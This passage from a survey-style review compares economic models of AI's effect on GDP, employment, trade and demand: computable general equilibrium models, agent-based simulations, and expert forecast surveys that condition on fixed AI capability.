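All three rows fit the same score, and little evidence favors one over the others. Lowering α from 7 to 3 more than doubles the forecast gain in gross domestic product (GDP), while changing the elasticities of substitution from 0.25 to 0.75 changes the gain by only 2.6 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from an assumption about AI rather than from the equations that link industries.

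### Why GDP rises three times as much as task savings

In the reference case, workers use AI for 46.7% of tasks, and equipment takes over another 9.1%. GDP is 29.8% higher than it would be without AI, and 18.3% to 45.9% higher across the sensitivity tests. Lennox and Dixon interpret the reference-case gain as the result of roughly two decades of adoption, or about 1.3% a year.

Savings on individual tasks together account for only 10.1 percentage points. Nearly all the rest comes from additional capital: 12.3 points from buildings, vehicles and other general capital, 6.1 from equipment for newly automated tasks, and 1.2 from equipment for tasks that machines already did.

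Lennox and Dixon hold the long-run return on capital fixed. AI makes capital more profitable, so investors add to it until the return falls back to its old level. In a simple economy where workers receive 60% of income, a 10% productivity gain would then raise output by about 17%. Much of the remaining increase comes from automation, because an automated task needs equipment in place of a worker. Industries that use a lot of capital, such as mining, also grow faster than average, helped by an assumed 10% increase in foreign demand for Australian exports.

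Households have to pay for the extra capital. Investment rises permanently from 34.5% to 40.7% of GDP, so consumption grows by only 16.2%, little more than half the percentage increase in GDP. Lennox and Dixon use consumption as their measure of welfare. They also acknowledge that the world may not save enough to keep the return on capital constant. In that case GDP would rise less.

### Large changes in work, small changes in employment

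Employment changes by between −22% and +13%, depending on the occupation. The next table shows the results for broad groups, in thousands of workers. The first column gives the labour that firms save through AI and other substitution, and the second gives the labour they need to produce more output.

| Occupation group | Labour saved | Labour added by higher output | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
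| Managers | −949 | +992 | +42 |
| Professionals | −1,792 | +1,713 | −78 |
| Technicians and trades | −513 | +638 | +124 |
| Community and personal services | −228 | +224 | −4 |
| Clerical and administrative | −629 | +441 | −187 |
| Sales | −177 | +154 | −23 |
| Machine operators and drivers | −259 | +334 | +75 |
| Labourers | −133 | +185 | +52 |
| **Total** | −4,684 | +4,684 | 0 |

Fewer than 2% of Australia's 17.3 million workers move between these groups, while AI changes how people do about two thirds of all work. Clerical workers lose the most jobs because their tasks are the easiest to automate. Most manual occupations grow, except delivery drivers, whose work scores unusually high for automation.

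Real wages rise in almost every occupation, most in manual jobs and least in clerical ones, and fall slightly for keyboard operators. Inequality between occupations hardly changes, but labour's share of income falls from 60.0% to 52.4%. Given the growth in GDP, this implies that total pay rises by roughly 13% and income from capital by more than 50%.

### Readiness and trade between countries

Models of several countries add the question of where the gains go. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, use a dynamic model from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), in which households and firms look ahead when they save and invest. It has only three broad sectors, far fewer than a typical CGE model. They start with a productivity gain for a benchmark country and scale it for each region:

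regional gain = benchmark gain × relative preparedness × relative exposure × access

Preparedness is an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Exposure is the share of jobs that AI could affect, and access is the availability of chips and other AI technology. In the more optimistic case, GDP after ten years is 5.4% higher in the United States, 4.4% in the European Union and Switzerland, 3.5% in China and 2.7% in low-income countries. If restrictions on technology halve the productivity gain in low-income countries and in emerging economies other than China, their GDP gain falls by about one percentage point on average.

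The ranking mostly reflects the formula, but some price effects are less obvious. AI raises productivity in rarely traded services, such as education and healthcare, more in the United States than elsewhere, so these services become cheaper there and the dollar loses value in real terms. Economists usually expect the opposite from a productivity boom, because their research has traditionally focused on gains in industries whose products are traded internationally.

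Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) model trade in more detail in *AI Meets Trade*, with 76 countries and 45 sectors. To estimate each sector's productivity gain over ten years, they multiply a 30% gain on affected tasks by the share of tasks exposed to AI and the expected rise in adoption. If half of a sector's tasks are exposed and adoption rises by 40 percentage points, its productivity increases by 6%. In their central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in real income per person in the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom of that range, and the United States, Switzerland and Luxembourg are near the top.

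Cheaper imports provide up to half of the gain from AI in some Latin American and central and eastern European countries. But when Filippucci and colleagues remove AI from one country at a time while all the others adopt it, the country without AI gains little overall. It still gets cheaper imports, but its exporters face cheaper competitors. The loss is greatest for countries that sell services such as finance.

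Estimates of readiness can be very unreliable. Filippucci and colleagues use data on either income and internet use or infrastructure and skills to estimate that as few as 0.04% of Indian firms use AI in their core business. Business surveys suggest much wider use, so they also try 9.3%, more than 200 times as high. With the higher figure, India and China gain about as much as the leading rich countries, whereas the IMF ranks China near the middle.

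These models also differ in how much GDP they produce from a given productivity gain.

| Model and case | Productivity gain | GDP gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lennox and Dixon, reference case | 10.1 points | 29.8% | 3.0 |
| Anthropic model, extreme scenario | 13.4% | 32.4% | 2.4 |
| Cerutti and colleagues, optimistic case | 2.4% | Nearly 4% | About 1.6 |
| Filippucci and colleagues | Varies by country | Varies by country | 1.5, assumed |

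The two models with the highest ratios include automation, which makes production more capital-intensive. The other two treat AI as a general rise in productivity. Lennox and Dixon also give capital unlimited time to adjust. How a model represents AI and investment can therefore change its GDP forecast by a factor of up to two, even if economists agree on the savings from AI.

### AI as a change in the production process

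The World Bank's MANAGE model, which economists use in more than 50 countries, now has a version in which AI changes the production equations. According to a United Nations session description, this version divides production into hardware and software and treats AI as capital made up of data, software and other intangible assets. Firms have to invest in this capital before they benefit, whereas a simple productivity shock would give them more output from the same inputs, as if AI cost nothing. The model uses an index of exposure to AI from the International Labour Organization (ILO) to set how easily each sector can substitute AI for workers.

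Poland was the first application. The World Bank's *AI Could Boost Poland's Economy by up to 12% by 2035* (2026) gives a GDP gain of 1.3% to 12.1%, depending on how fast firms invest, how well workers adapt and what the government does. The range within this model is about as wide as the gap between Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's. Because it comes from different scenarios, it doesn't show how much the new production structure matters. Applying a plain productivity shock of the same size to the Polish model would test that, but no such comparison appears to be public. In June 2026, Gmyrek wrote in *How to measure the economy-wide impact of AI* that the paper documenting the method was still to come.

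### What the models can say about takeoff

None of these models can forecast takeoff speed, because AI capability is an input in all of them.

| | Lennox and Dixon | Cerutti and colleagues | Filippucci and colleagues | MANAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Adoption | Calculated from costs | Assumed from readiness | Assumed from past technologies | Varies by scenario |
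| Compute | Calculated as part of AI services | Not modelled | Not modelled | No separate measure; AI capital depends on investment |
| Timing | Compares two long-run states | Year by year | Compares two states | Year by year |

The Australian model calculates how much firms spend on AI services, including computing hardware, but extra spending doesn't make AI more capable, and the model leaves out the kind of research that GATE's planner pays for. It also has no time dimension, so its growth can't accelerate. Lennox and Dixon note that even a modest increase in the rate of new ideas could eventually outweigh all the effects they calculate.

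The IMF model simulates the economy over time, but the boost to growth fades, mainly because three quarters of the assumed ten-year productivity gain arrives in the first five years. World GDP is 2.4% higher after five years and nearly 4% higher after ten.

In MANAGE, higher output funds more investment, including investment in AI, which creates a feedback loop. The World Bank describes the model as largely neoclassical, with labour growth that depends mostly on demographics. In such models, each addition to capital normally raises output by less than the last, so the loop weakens. Investment alone could sustain rapid growth if AI capital replaced workers almost completely, but acceleration would also require AI or other technology to keep improving. The published description does not include any effect of research on AI capability.

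The models are still useful alongside a takeoff forecast. A forecaster who expects AI to reach a certain capability could represent it with new exposure scores and productivity gains, then calculate which industries would grow and how much investment they would need. The forecaster would need another model to estimate the time between capability levels.

### What market clearing assumes

Some results hold in more than one model. GDP rises by more than the direct productivity gain whenever the capital stock can grow. Capital's share of income rises in the Australian and Anthropic models, and the World Bank likewise finds that the gains in Poland tend to go to capital. Clerical jobs in Australia and financial jobs in Poland decline, while construction grows in both countries. This last agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both models rely on the ILO's work to measure exposure.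 The Australian model adapts the ILO's method, and the Polish model uses the ILO's own index.

Full employment is an assumption in the Australian and OECD models. In the Australian model, AI and other substitution save the labour of 4.7 million people, 27% of the workforce, and wages adjust until higher output creates work for the same number. If output created only 90% of the work needed, about 470,000 people would be without jobs, but the equations exclude that outcome. The near-universal rise in wages also depends on capital being available without limit at a fixed return. In the Anthropic model, average wages fell when the supply of capital was weak.

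The Polish model's job forecast depends heavily on how easily workers can move between sectors. According to TVP World's *World Bank: AI could lift Poland's GDP 12% by 2035*, the shortfall in 2035 is 3,000 jobs if they can move easily, but 341,000, or about 2% of Polish employment, if they can't. Neither figure includes the further layoffs that follow when unemployed people spend less. The Anthropic model also omits these layoffs, as does any model in which every firm can sell its output at some price.

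## Agent-based simulations of an economy with AI

Agent-based models simulate separate firms and households and don't require markets to clear, so they can include the lasting unemployment and shortfalls in demand that the equilibrium models exclude.

### One quarter at a time

*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic cycle. In each period, every agent observes part of the economy and chooses an action, and the combined actions determine the state of the economy in the next period.

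The macroeconomic model with the most impact so far, according to the review *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024), covers Austria. Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, gave it one agent for each of the country's 8.8 million residents and more than half a million businesses. Each period is a quarter and has five steps:

1. Firms and households forecast growth and inflation by extrapolating from past values.
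2. The program draws random shocks to these forecasts and to exports, imports and government spending.
3. Firms look for loans and workers. They take turns in random order to pick from the applicants.
4. Firms produce, and customers visit them in random order. Large firms and cheap firms are more likely to get a visit.
5. The program updates everyone's money, debts and stocks of goods, which carry over to the next quarter.

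If exports fall and some firms can't sell everything they have made, they use up their stocks, produce less and lay off workers in the next quarter. Those workers spend less, so other firms lose sales too. If a firm goes bankrupt, its bank writes off the loan and may have to lend less to everyone else. Austrian unemployment benefit limits the fall in spending by replacing 55% of net pay. Households in the model spend about 94% of their income on consumption, so each €100 of lost pay cuts spending by roughly €42 instead of €94.

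The damage can last because expectations are partly self-fulfilling. Firms that expect 1% growth plan to produce about 1% more, and if nothing stops them, output grows by about 1%. A slump that lowers their expectations can therefore slow growth even after the shock has passed.

Poledna and colleagues' model contains no AI, but its rule for how customers choose shops also shows how the order in which firms adopt AI could have lasting effects. If one shop adopts AI a year before its rival and cuts its prices, it attracts more customers and grows, and its larger size then attracts still more. The rival can remain smaller even after adopting the same AI. An equilibrium model that compares two end states would treat the shops as equals once their costs were the same.

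Because the results depend on random draws, Poledna and colleagues run each forecast 500 times and average the results. An average can hide the outcomes that matter most. If GDP fell by 20% in one run out of ten and didn't change in the others, the average fall would be only 2%.

### Qian and Liu's five models

Qian and Liu's *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (2025) has no separate decision-makers, although they describe it as agent-based. It consists of five formulas for a country's total output, in which all workers are alike and all AI agents are alike. The formulas don't include hiring, price-setting or anyone running out of money, so they can't produce unemployment or a fall in demand.

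Model 1 contains only people. Output is φN^α R^(1−α), where N is the number of workers, R is the capital stock, φ is efficiency and α is labour's share of income. With Chinese data, output stays at $9.03 trillion a year because none of these inputs changes.

Model 2 gives 15% of the capital to AI collaborators. This leaves people with less capital, but AI multiplies what they produce by

1 + γ(R_A/R_H)^β (1 + δs)^β

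R_A is the capital used by AI, and R_H is the capital used by people. The maturity of AI, s, rises from near 0 to 1 along an S-curve, and δ is 0.2, so mature AI uses its capital 20% more effectively. The constants γ and β, which set the strength of the effect, are 0.55 and 0.35.

Model 3 adds network effects by multiplying output by 1 + 0.07(A/N)², where A is the number of AI agents. In Model 4, AI produces on its own instead of helping people, with 5% of the capital and its own efficiency. Model 5 is Model 4 with the network effect applied to AI's output.

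Qian and Liu report that Model 2's output is 23.4% above Model 1's after 20 years, but they give no totals for Models 4 and 5. The table gives totals for all five models, calculated from their formulas and inputs.

| Model | What it adds | Output relative to Model 1, at the start | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People only | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | AI collaborators | +21.8% | +23.4% |
| 3 | Network effects | +22.1% | +24.3% |
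| 4 | AI as an independent producer | +58% | +84% |
| 5 | Independent AI with network effects | +58% | +85% |

Almost all of Model 2's gain comes at the start, and 20 years of better AI raise output by only another 1.3%. The size of the initial jump depends on γ, which Qian and Liu took from an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant finished a coding task 55.8% faster. They also cite a 14% gain among customer service workers. If γ were 0.14, the gain after 20 years would be about 1%.

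Network effects add little to output in Qian and Liu's model, although the paper calls them "key accelerators". Qian and Liu report gains of 0.15% in the first year and 0.40% by the twentieth. Their published inputs instead imply gains of about 0.28% and 0.73%, which are still small.

The large jump in Model 4 comes from how the paper estimates AI's efficiency. It fits human efficiency to China's output in 2010, calculates what people would have produced in 2019 at that efficiency, and attributes the rest of 2019 output to AI. This implies that AI produced 40% of China's GDP in 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release, because any other improvement in Chinese productivity over those nine years is also attributed to AI. The resulting efficiency is 481 for AI and 90 for people. If both were 90, Model 4's gain after 20 years would be 14% instead of 84%.

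Qian and Liu applied the same formulas to the United States in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025). These formulas would attribute about 30% of American output in 2019 to AI, so neither paper's comparison between AI as a helper and AI as a producer is good evidence about real economies.

### AI systems that apply for jobs

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labour market, which is much closer to what agent-based models are for. AI systems apply for vacancies alongside people, pass screening, and get hired and dismissed. The firms' customers buy more when prices fall. The simulation ran 30 times for each setting.

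When AI costs 70% of the human wage, unemployment rises by 4.1 percentage points (95% interval 3.5 to 4.6), and 12.2 fewer people have jobs. These two figures imply a labour force of only about 300. Layoffs account for 7.2 of the lost jobs and reduced hiring for 5.0, though most laid-off workers find work again.

Unemployment rises more when AI is expensive than when it is cheap. When AI costs as much as a person, unemployment rises by 9.2 percentage points, even though firms dismiss nobody. AI fills vacancies that people would otherwise have filled, but it doesn't make production cheaper, so firms have no reason to expand. Cheap AI also takes jobs, but it lowers costs, which increases sales and creates some new jobs for people.

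The result therefore depends heavily on how customers respond to lower prices. If a 10% price cut raises sales by 20%, a firm needs many more workers, human or artificial. If the same cut raises sales by 5%, the firm may need fewer people. Fofanah finds that this response determines how many workers AI displaces, while screening affects only which applicants get the jobs.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) simulates households whose wealth grows at different rates, but assumes that demand never falls short. The economy always produces as much as it can, and investment absorbs whatever people don't consume. The model is therefore better suited to studying who ends up owning the economy than to studying shortfalls in demand. In its simulation of a country that imports its AI and pays foreign owners about an eighth of its output for it, foreigners eventually own around 70%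 of the capital stock. Wossnig uses the model to rank taxes and makes no point forecasts.

### When workers can't afford the output

Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, examines the demand shortfall that Wossnig rules out. The paper's stress test uses an equation for the whole economy, in which labour's share of income falls as AI replaces workers and rises as new tasks appear. It is not agent-based, because it has no separate firms or households. It also includes a feedback loop in which lower wages reduce spending, weaker sales reduce profits, and firms respond by automating faster.

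Chen assumes that people spend 85% of income from work and 15% of income from capital. If labour's share is s, consumption as a share of output is

0.85s + 0.15(1 − s)

When s is at its starting value of 56%, consumption is 54% of output. If s falls to 40%, consumption falls to 43% of output. People would then consume a fifth less if output stayed the same, and output would have to grow by at least 26% to keep consumption from falling. Chen acknowledges that owners of capital probably spend 30% to 40% of their income. If they spend 35%, output would have to grow by only about 15%.

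The test has three scenarios, in which AI capability grows by 5%, 20% or 40% a year. In the slowest, labour's share declines gradually. Over ten years without government action, consumption falls by 5% to 12% in the middle scenario and by 15% to 30% in the fastest. For comparison, American consumption fell by 5% in the 2007–2009 recession. Chen also ran the model 2,000 times with different inputs. In the median run, new tasks absorb the displaced workers, but in about 14% of runs demand falls short by more than 30%. That percentage depends on the ranges Chen chose for the inputs, so it isn't the probability of a crisis.

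The paper's mathematics is less reliable than its general point. Chen gives a formula for how fast capability must grow before the feedback becomes explosive. With the paper's own inputs, this threshold is about 44% a year even if AI creates no new tasks, yet Chen calls the 40% scenario explosive. Chen also writes in one place that labour's share falls by 20% to 40% in the middle scenario, and in another that it collapses towards zero.

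Chen's spending rule is still useful for checking other forecasts. In the Anthropic model's extreme scenario, GDP rises by 32.4%, but under Chen's rule the fall in labour's share would limit the rise in consumption to 8%. Investors, governments and foreign buyers would have to purchase about 65% more to absorb the rest of the added output. Demand could therefore fall short of output even if nobody consumes less than today. Falling prices, government transfers and a boom in data centre construction could all prevent this. In Chen's middle scenario, a transfer rate of 10% that starts within six months keeps labour's share above 40%.

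### Accuracy against equilibrium and statistical models

Poledna and colleagues tested their model on Austria between 2010 and 2019. They started it from 39 quarters and forecast up to three years ahead each time. They compared it with a standard equilibrium model of the kind central banks use, and benchmarked both against an autoregression, a simple formula that predicts growth from its previous value. The table gives the typical error in the forecast level of GDP.

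| Forecast horizon | Autoregression | Equilibrium model | Agent-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.52% | 0.51% | 0.51% |
| 1 year | 1.26% | 1.36% | 1.33% |
| 2 years | 2.12% | 2.16% | 2.19% |
| 3 years | 2.89% | 2.78% | 2.97% |

Poledna and colleagues are right that their agent-based model can compete with standard ones, but with millions of simulated agents it forecast GDP no better than an autoregression with two parameters. Its three-year error was about half that of a larger statistical model that forecasts eight variables together, but that model was a weak competitor, since the autoregression beat it by a similar margin. Neither of the agent-based model's differences from these two models was statistically significant.

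In a second test, Poledna and colleagues gave the models the actual path of foreign trade and used them to forecast the rest of the economy. (The agent-based model and the autoregression also received actual government spending.) This is closer to how a forecaster might use such a model for AI, by supplying a path for AI and calculating its effects. The three-year error for GDP fell to 1.44% for the autoregression, 1.26% for the agent-based model and 0.97% for the equilibrium model. Only the equilibrium model was significantly better than the autoregression, though its forecasts of household consumption became much worse.

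The agent-based model can also forecast individual industries, which would be valuable for studying AI, but its accuracy varies widely between industries. After three years, its error for information and communication, one of the industries closest to AI, was 65% larger than a statistical model's. For real estate, its error was almost four times the statistical model's.

Good results in one country may not carry over to others. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz, 2026) uses a much smaller model, with about 2,000 workers. Its average error for Austrian growth was 0.42 percentage points in five non-crisis years, about as good as the best professional forecaster. But the same model overestimated growth by an average of 3.7 points in Germany and 2.76 in France. Jaraiz also excluded runs that ended in mass bankruptcy or runaway inflation. This is reasonable when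 forecasting an ordinary year, but in a study of AI those runs could be the most important. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues, 2024) extends Poledna and colleagues' model to all 38 OECD countries, which allows a broader test.

### What the tests imply for AI

The model's success at forecasting the Austrian economy of the 2010s is weak evidence that it could forecast an economy transformed by AI. Poledna and colleagues used official statistics to set the labour, equipment and materials that each industry needs per unit of output, and held these quantities fixed during each forecast. Firms in the model therefore can't replace an accountant with software, however cheap the software becomes. To study AI, a modeller would have to replace the fixed quantities with assumptions about automation, which the past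 forecasts don't test.

The rule for expectations would also need to change. The agents extrapolate from past growth, so unlike GATE's planner, they would not build data centres years before AI became profitable. Real investors probably fall between the two. Models of this type may also be least accurate when the economy changes suddenly. Mi and colleagues' hybrid of learned household behaviour and economic equations came within 0.8% of the actual levels of American output, consumption and productive capital in 2024, but it was less accurate around abrupt turning points such as the pandemic of 2020.

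None of these simulations forecasts compute or takeoff speed. Qian and Liu set AI capability in advance to follow an S-curve and add 5 million AI agents a year, so higher output never pays for more or better AI. They base the curve's speed on the spread of the internet in China and its midpoint on the launch of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Fofanah sets the price of AI, and Poledna and colleagues leave it out.

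An agent-based takeoff model would need to simulate laboratories that raise money, compete for chips and decide when to train a new system. It could show how a failed funding round or a rival's release changes the pace of progress, which a model with a single planner can't. But it would still need a rule for how much research each improvement takes, so its forecasts would be subject to the same uncertainty about returns to research that makes simpler models disagree.

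## Expert forecasts when AI capability is held fixed

Economic forecasters can disagree about how much AI will progress, or about how much the same AI would change the economy. Most economic models take AI capability as an input, so comparing their results doesn't show which disagreement is larger. A survey can separate the two by asking all forecasters to assume the same AI capabilities.

### Forecasts from economists and AI insiders

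Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collects 14 forecasts published between 2023 and 2025, most of them for the following decade. Nearly all the economists, banks and official institutions on his list expect AI to add less than three percentage points to annual growth. People close to AI companies often expect far more. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei's figure of 10–15% annual growth and the 30% or more in Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) puts the gap between the lowest and highest published forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

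The table shows five of the forecasts, including those from the bank Goldman Sachs, the Penn Wharton Budget Model at the University of Pennsylvania, and the economists Korinek and Suh.

| Forecast | Effect on annual growth | Assumption about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | +0.07 points | Affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton | +0.15 points | Affects about 10% of current GDP |
| Goldman Sachs | +1.5 points | Could replace up to a quarter of current work |
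| Korinek and Suh | 18% in total | Can do all work within 20 years |
| GATE | 30% in total | Can do most tasks within two decades |

Forecast growth rises with the amount of work that AI is assumed to take over. This fits Cunningham's explanation of the split, which *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises as agreement about the economics and disagreement about whether transformative AI will arrive. But the assumptions in the table mix capability with adoption. Acemoglu's 4.6%, for example, depends partly on how many tasks firms could profitably automate, which is a judgement about economics.

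Some of the forecasts on the list also rely on others. The estimates from the IMF and the European Central Bank adapt Acemoglu's method, and the Bank for International Settlements took its assumed productivity gain from two earlier forecasts on the list. At the high end, GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, doesn't personally expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

### Three levels of AI capability

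Karger and colleagues ran their survey with the Forecasting Research Institute between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments), and 401 members of the American public. The questions took about eight hours to answer on average.

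Respondents first forecast the American economy given everything they believed about AI. They then forecast it again under three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can handle almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
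- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and can compress years of research into months or days.

An ability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person does today. The scenarios do not specify how widely AI is adopted, and according to the instructions, regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay adoption.

The table gives the average probability of each scenario and the median forecast of annual GDP growth. The ranges in brackets run from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th. Respondents gave only a best guess for the slow and moderate scenarios.

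| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of slow progress | 39% | 38% | 45% | 41% |
| Chance of moderate progress | 47% | 46% | 42% | 41% |
| Chance of rapid progress | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |
| Growth 2025–2029, no scenario | 2.5% (1.0–4.0) | 2.5% (1.2–4.4) | 2.5% (1.0–4.0) | 2.4% (1.0–3.9) |
| Growth 2025–2029, slow | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Growth 2025–2029, moderate | 2.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
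| Growth 2025–2029, rapid | 3.3% (1.2–5.5) | 3.7% (2.2–6.5) | 3.7% (2.0–6.0) | 3.5% (2.0–6.0) |
| Growth 2045–2049, rapid | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) | 5.3% (2.3–9.3) | 4.0% (1.0–7.0) | 4.5% (2.5–7.1) |

The typical economist expects AI that outperforms people at most tasks to raise growth by less than one percentage point by the end of the decade. Even the growth forecast for 2045–2049 is below the 4.06% the United States averaged between 1951 and 1973.

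Economists and AI experts give rapid progress almost the same probability, so their long-run forecasts differ mainly because of its expected effects. For 2045–2049, weighting the economists' growth forecasts by their own scenario probabilities gives about 2.6%. Using the AI experts' probabilities instead leaves the result at 2.6%, while using the AI experts' growth forecasts raises it to 3.6%. (Medians don't combine exactly, so these figures are only a rough guide.)

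### The spread that remains

Assuming a particular pace of AI progress removes little of the uncertainty in economists' growth forecasts. The standard deviation of their pooled forecasts for 2025–2029 is 1.49 percentage points. It falls to 1.36 if progress is slow or moderate but rises to 1.98 if progress is rapid, so economists are less sure how highly capable AI would affect growth than they are about growth overall.

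Karger and colleagues fit a probability distribution to each forecaster's percentiles. They then divide the variance into four parts by separating each forecaster's own uncertainty from differences between forecasters, both within and between scenarios.

| Source of variance in economists' growth forecasts | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
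| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Excluding individual forecasters' uncertainty, about 98% of the disagreement is about how AI affects growth. The other groups show the same pattern. The disagreement is much larger for some outcomes. Differences within scenarios account for 40% of the variance in economists' forecasts of labour force participation in 2050, and 62% in AI experts' forecasts.

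Karger and colleagues could only partly separate the scenarios because they collected percentiles for rapid progress but not for the other two. They therefore combined slow and moderate progress, so disagreement about which of the two is more likely counts as disagreement about economics. This matters because economists disagree widely about the chance of slow progress, with a quarter putting it at 17% or less and another quarter at 60% or more. But the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart, so separating them would probably shift less than two of the 16 percentage points.

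A second survey gives similar evidence. In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked 54 economists many of the same questions. Their median probability of rapid progress was 20%, twice the 10% median in the main survey, yet their median growth forecast without a scenario was still 2.5%. The surveys had different respondents as well as different dates, so comparing them doesn't cleanly show how economists' growth forecasts change when they change their minds about AI. Both surveys ended before METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview, and economists might now consider rapid progress more likely.

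### Why Cunningham could still be right about the insiders

The tiny share for disagreement about AI depends on how much the respondents think AI matters. In the formula that Karger and colleagues use, this part of the variance equals

variance of forecasters' probabilities of rapid progress × (extra growth from rapid progress)²

Their published shares imply that rapid AI progress would add about one percentage point to growth in 2025–2029. This effect is so small that even strong disagreement about the speed of AI progress would hardly change the growth forecasts. If everyone instead expected rapid progress to add ten points, the variance due to that disagreement would be a hundred times larger. It would then exceed the variance due to disagreement about economics, provided that stayed the same. The two would be equal at about seven points.

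Karger and colleagues give a worked example with two invented forecasters. One expects 8% growth under rapid AI progress and gives that scenario a 40% chance, while the other expects 6% growth and gives it a 10% chance. In this example, disagreement about AI progress accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about its effects accounts for only 3%.

Cunningham's claim could therefore hold for people who already accept that very capable AI would bring double-digit growth, while the survey's finding holds for most economists. Those two groups would then disagree mainly about economics.

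Two features of the analysis also reduce the influence of people with extreme views. Karger and colleagues cap growth at 10% when they pool the forecasts, so a forecast of 30% counts as 10%. This keeps a few outliers from dominating the variance. They then drop forecasters whose answers are mathematically inconsistent, including 7% of economists and 22% of AI experts for growth in 2025–2029. People who think rapid progress is likely and would greatly change growth can fail this check more easily, because their overall forecast has to be wide enough to include growth both with and without rapid progress.

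The survey may also have missed many insiders. Only 30 AI industry professionals completed it, out of more than 2,000 on the invitation lists. In Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a superforecaster who took part suggests that those who saw the least impact from AI may have been the most willing to spend time on it. Amodei's 10–15% is far above the AI experts' median, but a quarter of those experts forecast growth of at least 10% for 2045–2049 under rapid progress.

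### Starting beliefs about growth

Another explanation is that economists and technologists start from different beliefs about how fast an economy can grow. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote GATE, argues that acceleration has ample precedent, since growth was faster in farming societies than among hunter-gatherers and rose again after the Industrial Revolution. He also points to double-digit growth in East Asia, though those economies were catching up with richer ones.

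Economists in the survey drew the opposite lesson from history. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever had. Others pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. People who start from the past century of American growth will treat 3.5% as a large effect, but those who look back 10,000 years may see 20% as the next step in a pattern.

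The survey partly supports this explanation, because people who assume the same AI capabilities still disagree about growth. But they don't divide neatly into two camps. Forecasts differ more within each group than between the groups, and under rapid progress the typical AI expert's forecast for 2025–2029 is only 0.4 percentage points above the typical economist's. The survey also showed respondents historical growth rates next to the questions, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge may have pulled everyone's forecasts towards past rates.

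The survey also didn't measure what respondents believed about growth before they considered AI, so we can't tell whether their forecasts reflect a starting belief or a reasoned view about bottlenecks, such as the weak links that Coey emphasises. Slow adoption could also explain the low growth forecasts, and economists' other answers partly test this. If AI progress is rapid, they expect AI to assist with 24% of working hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024, which helps explain why they forecast so little extra growth this decade. But they expect the share to reach 62% by 2050 and still forecast growth of only 3.5%, so slow adoption can't be the whole reason.

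### What the scenarios leave open

Each scenario combines research, software, creative work and robotics. Two people who assume rapid progress may therefore picture different AI, and the analysis would count the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because respondents who departed from the descriptions usually did so in the same way, expecting faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

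The superforecaster Bayesian Investor considers the problem small for 2030 but serious for later decades. The scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030, but respondents have to make their own assumptions about its progress over the following 20 years. Bayesian Investor expects AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s under either moderate or rapid progress, only a couple of years later in the moderate case, and forecasts annual growth of 32% from 2030 to 2050. This long-run forecast is based on AI progress, yet it hardly changes between scenarios. Under Karger and colleagues' method, the gap between this forecast and a typical economist's would count as a disagreement about economics, even if it arose because the economist expected AI to stop improving after 2030.

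The same critic doubts that anyone can separate capability from adoption over such long periods. Adoption is slow partly because existing companies have to reorganise and retrain their staff. AI that could run new companies with few human employees would avoid much of that delay, so greater capability would itself speed up adoption.

The survey could also completely miss a boom between its two forecast periods, 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. The first period ends before AI has to reach the level in the scenario. If growth were 2.4% for four years and then jumped to 10% in 2029, the average would be only 3.9%. A modest forecast for this period is therefore compatible with a boom that starts around 2030, as in the Anthropic model's extreme scenario. One economist explained that AI would raise growth most while it was spreading, so growth in the second period would be much lower if the boom had ended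 by 2045.

Even a perfect measure of disagreement would not show whose model of the economy is right. Researchers will eventually be able to check the forecasts against actual growth, but they can check conditional forecasts only for the scenario that occurs.
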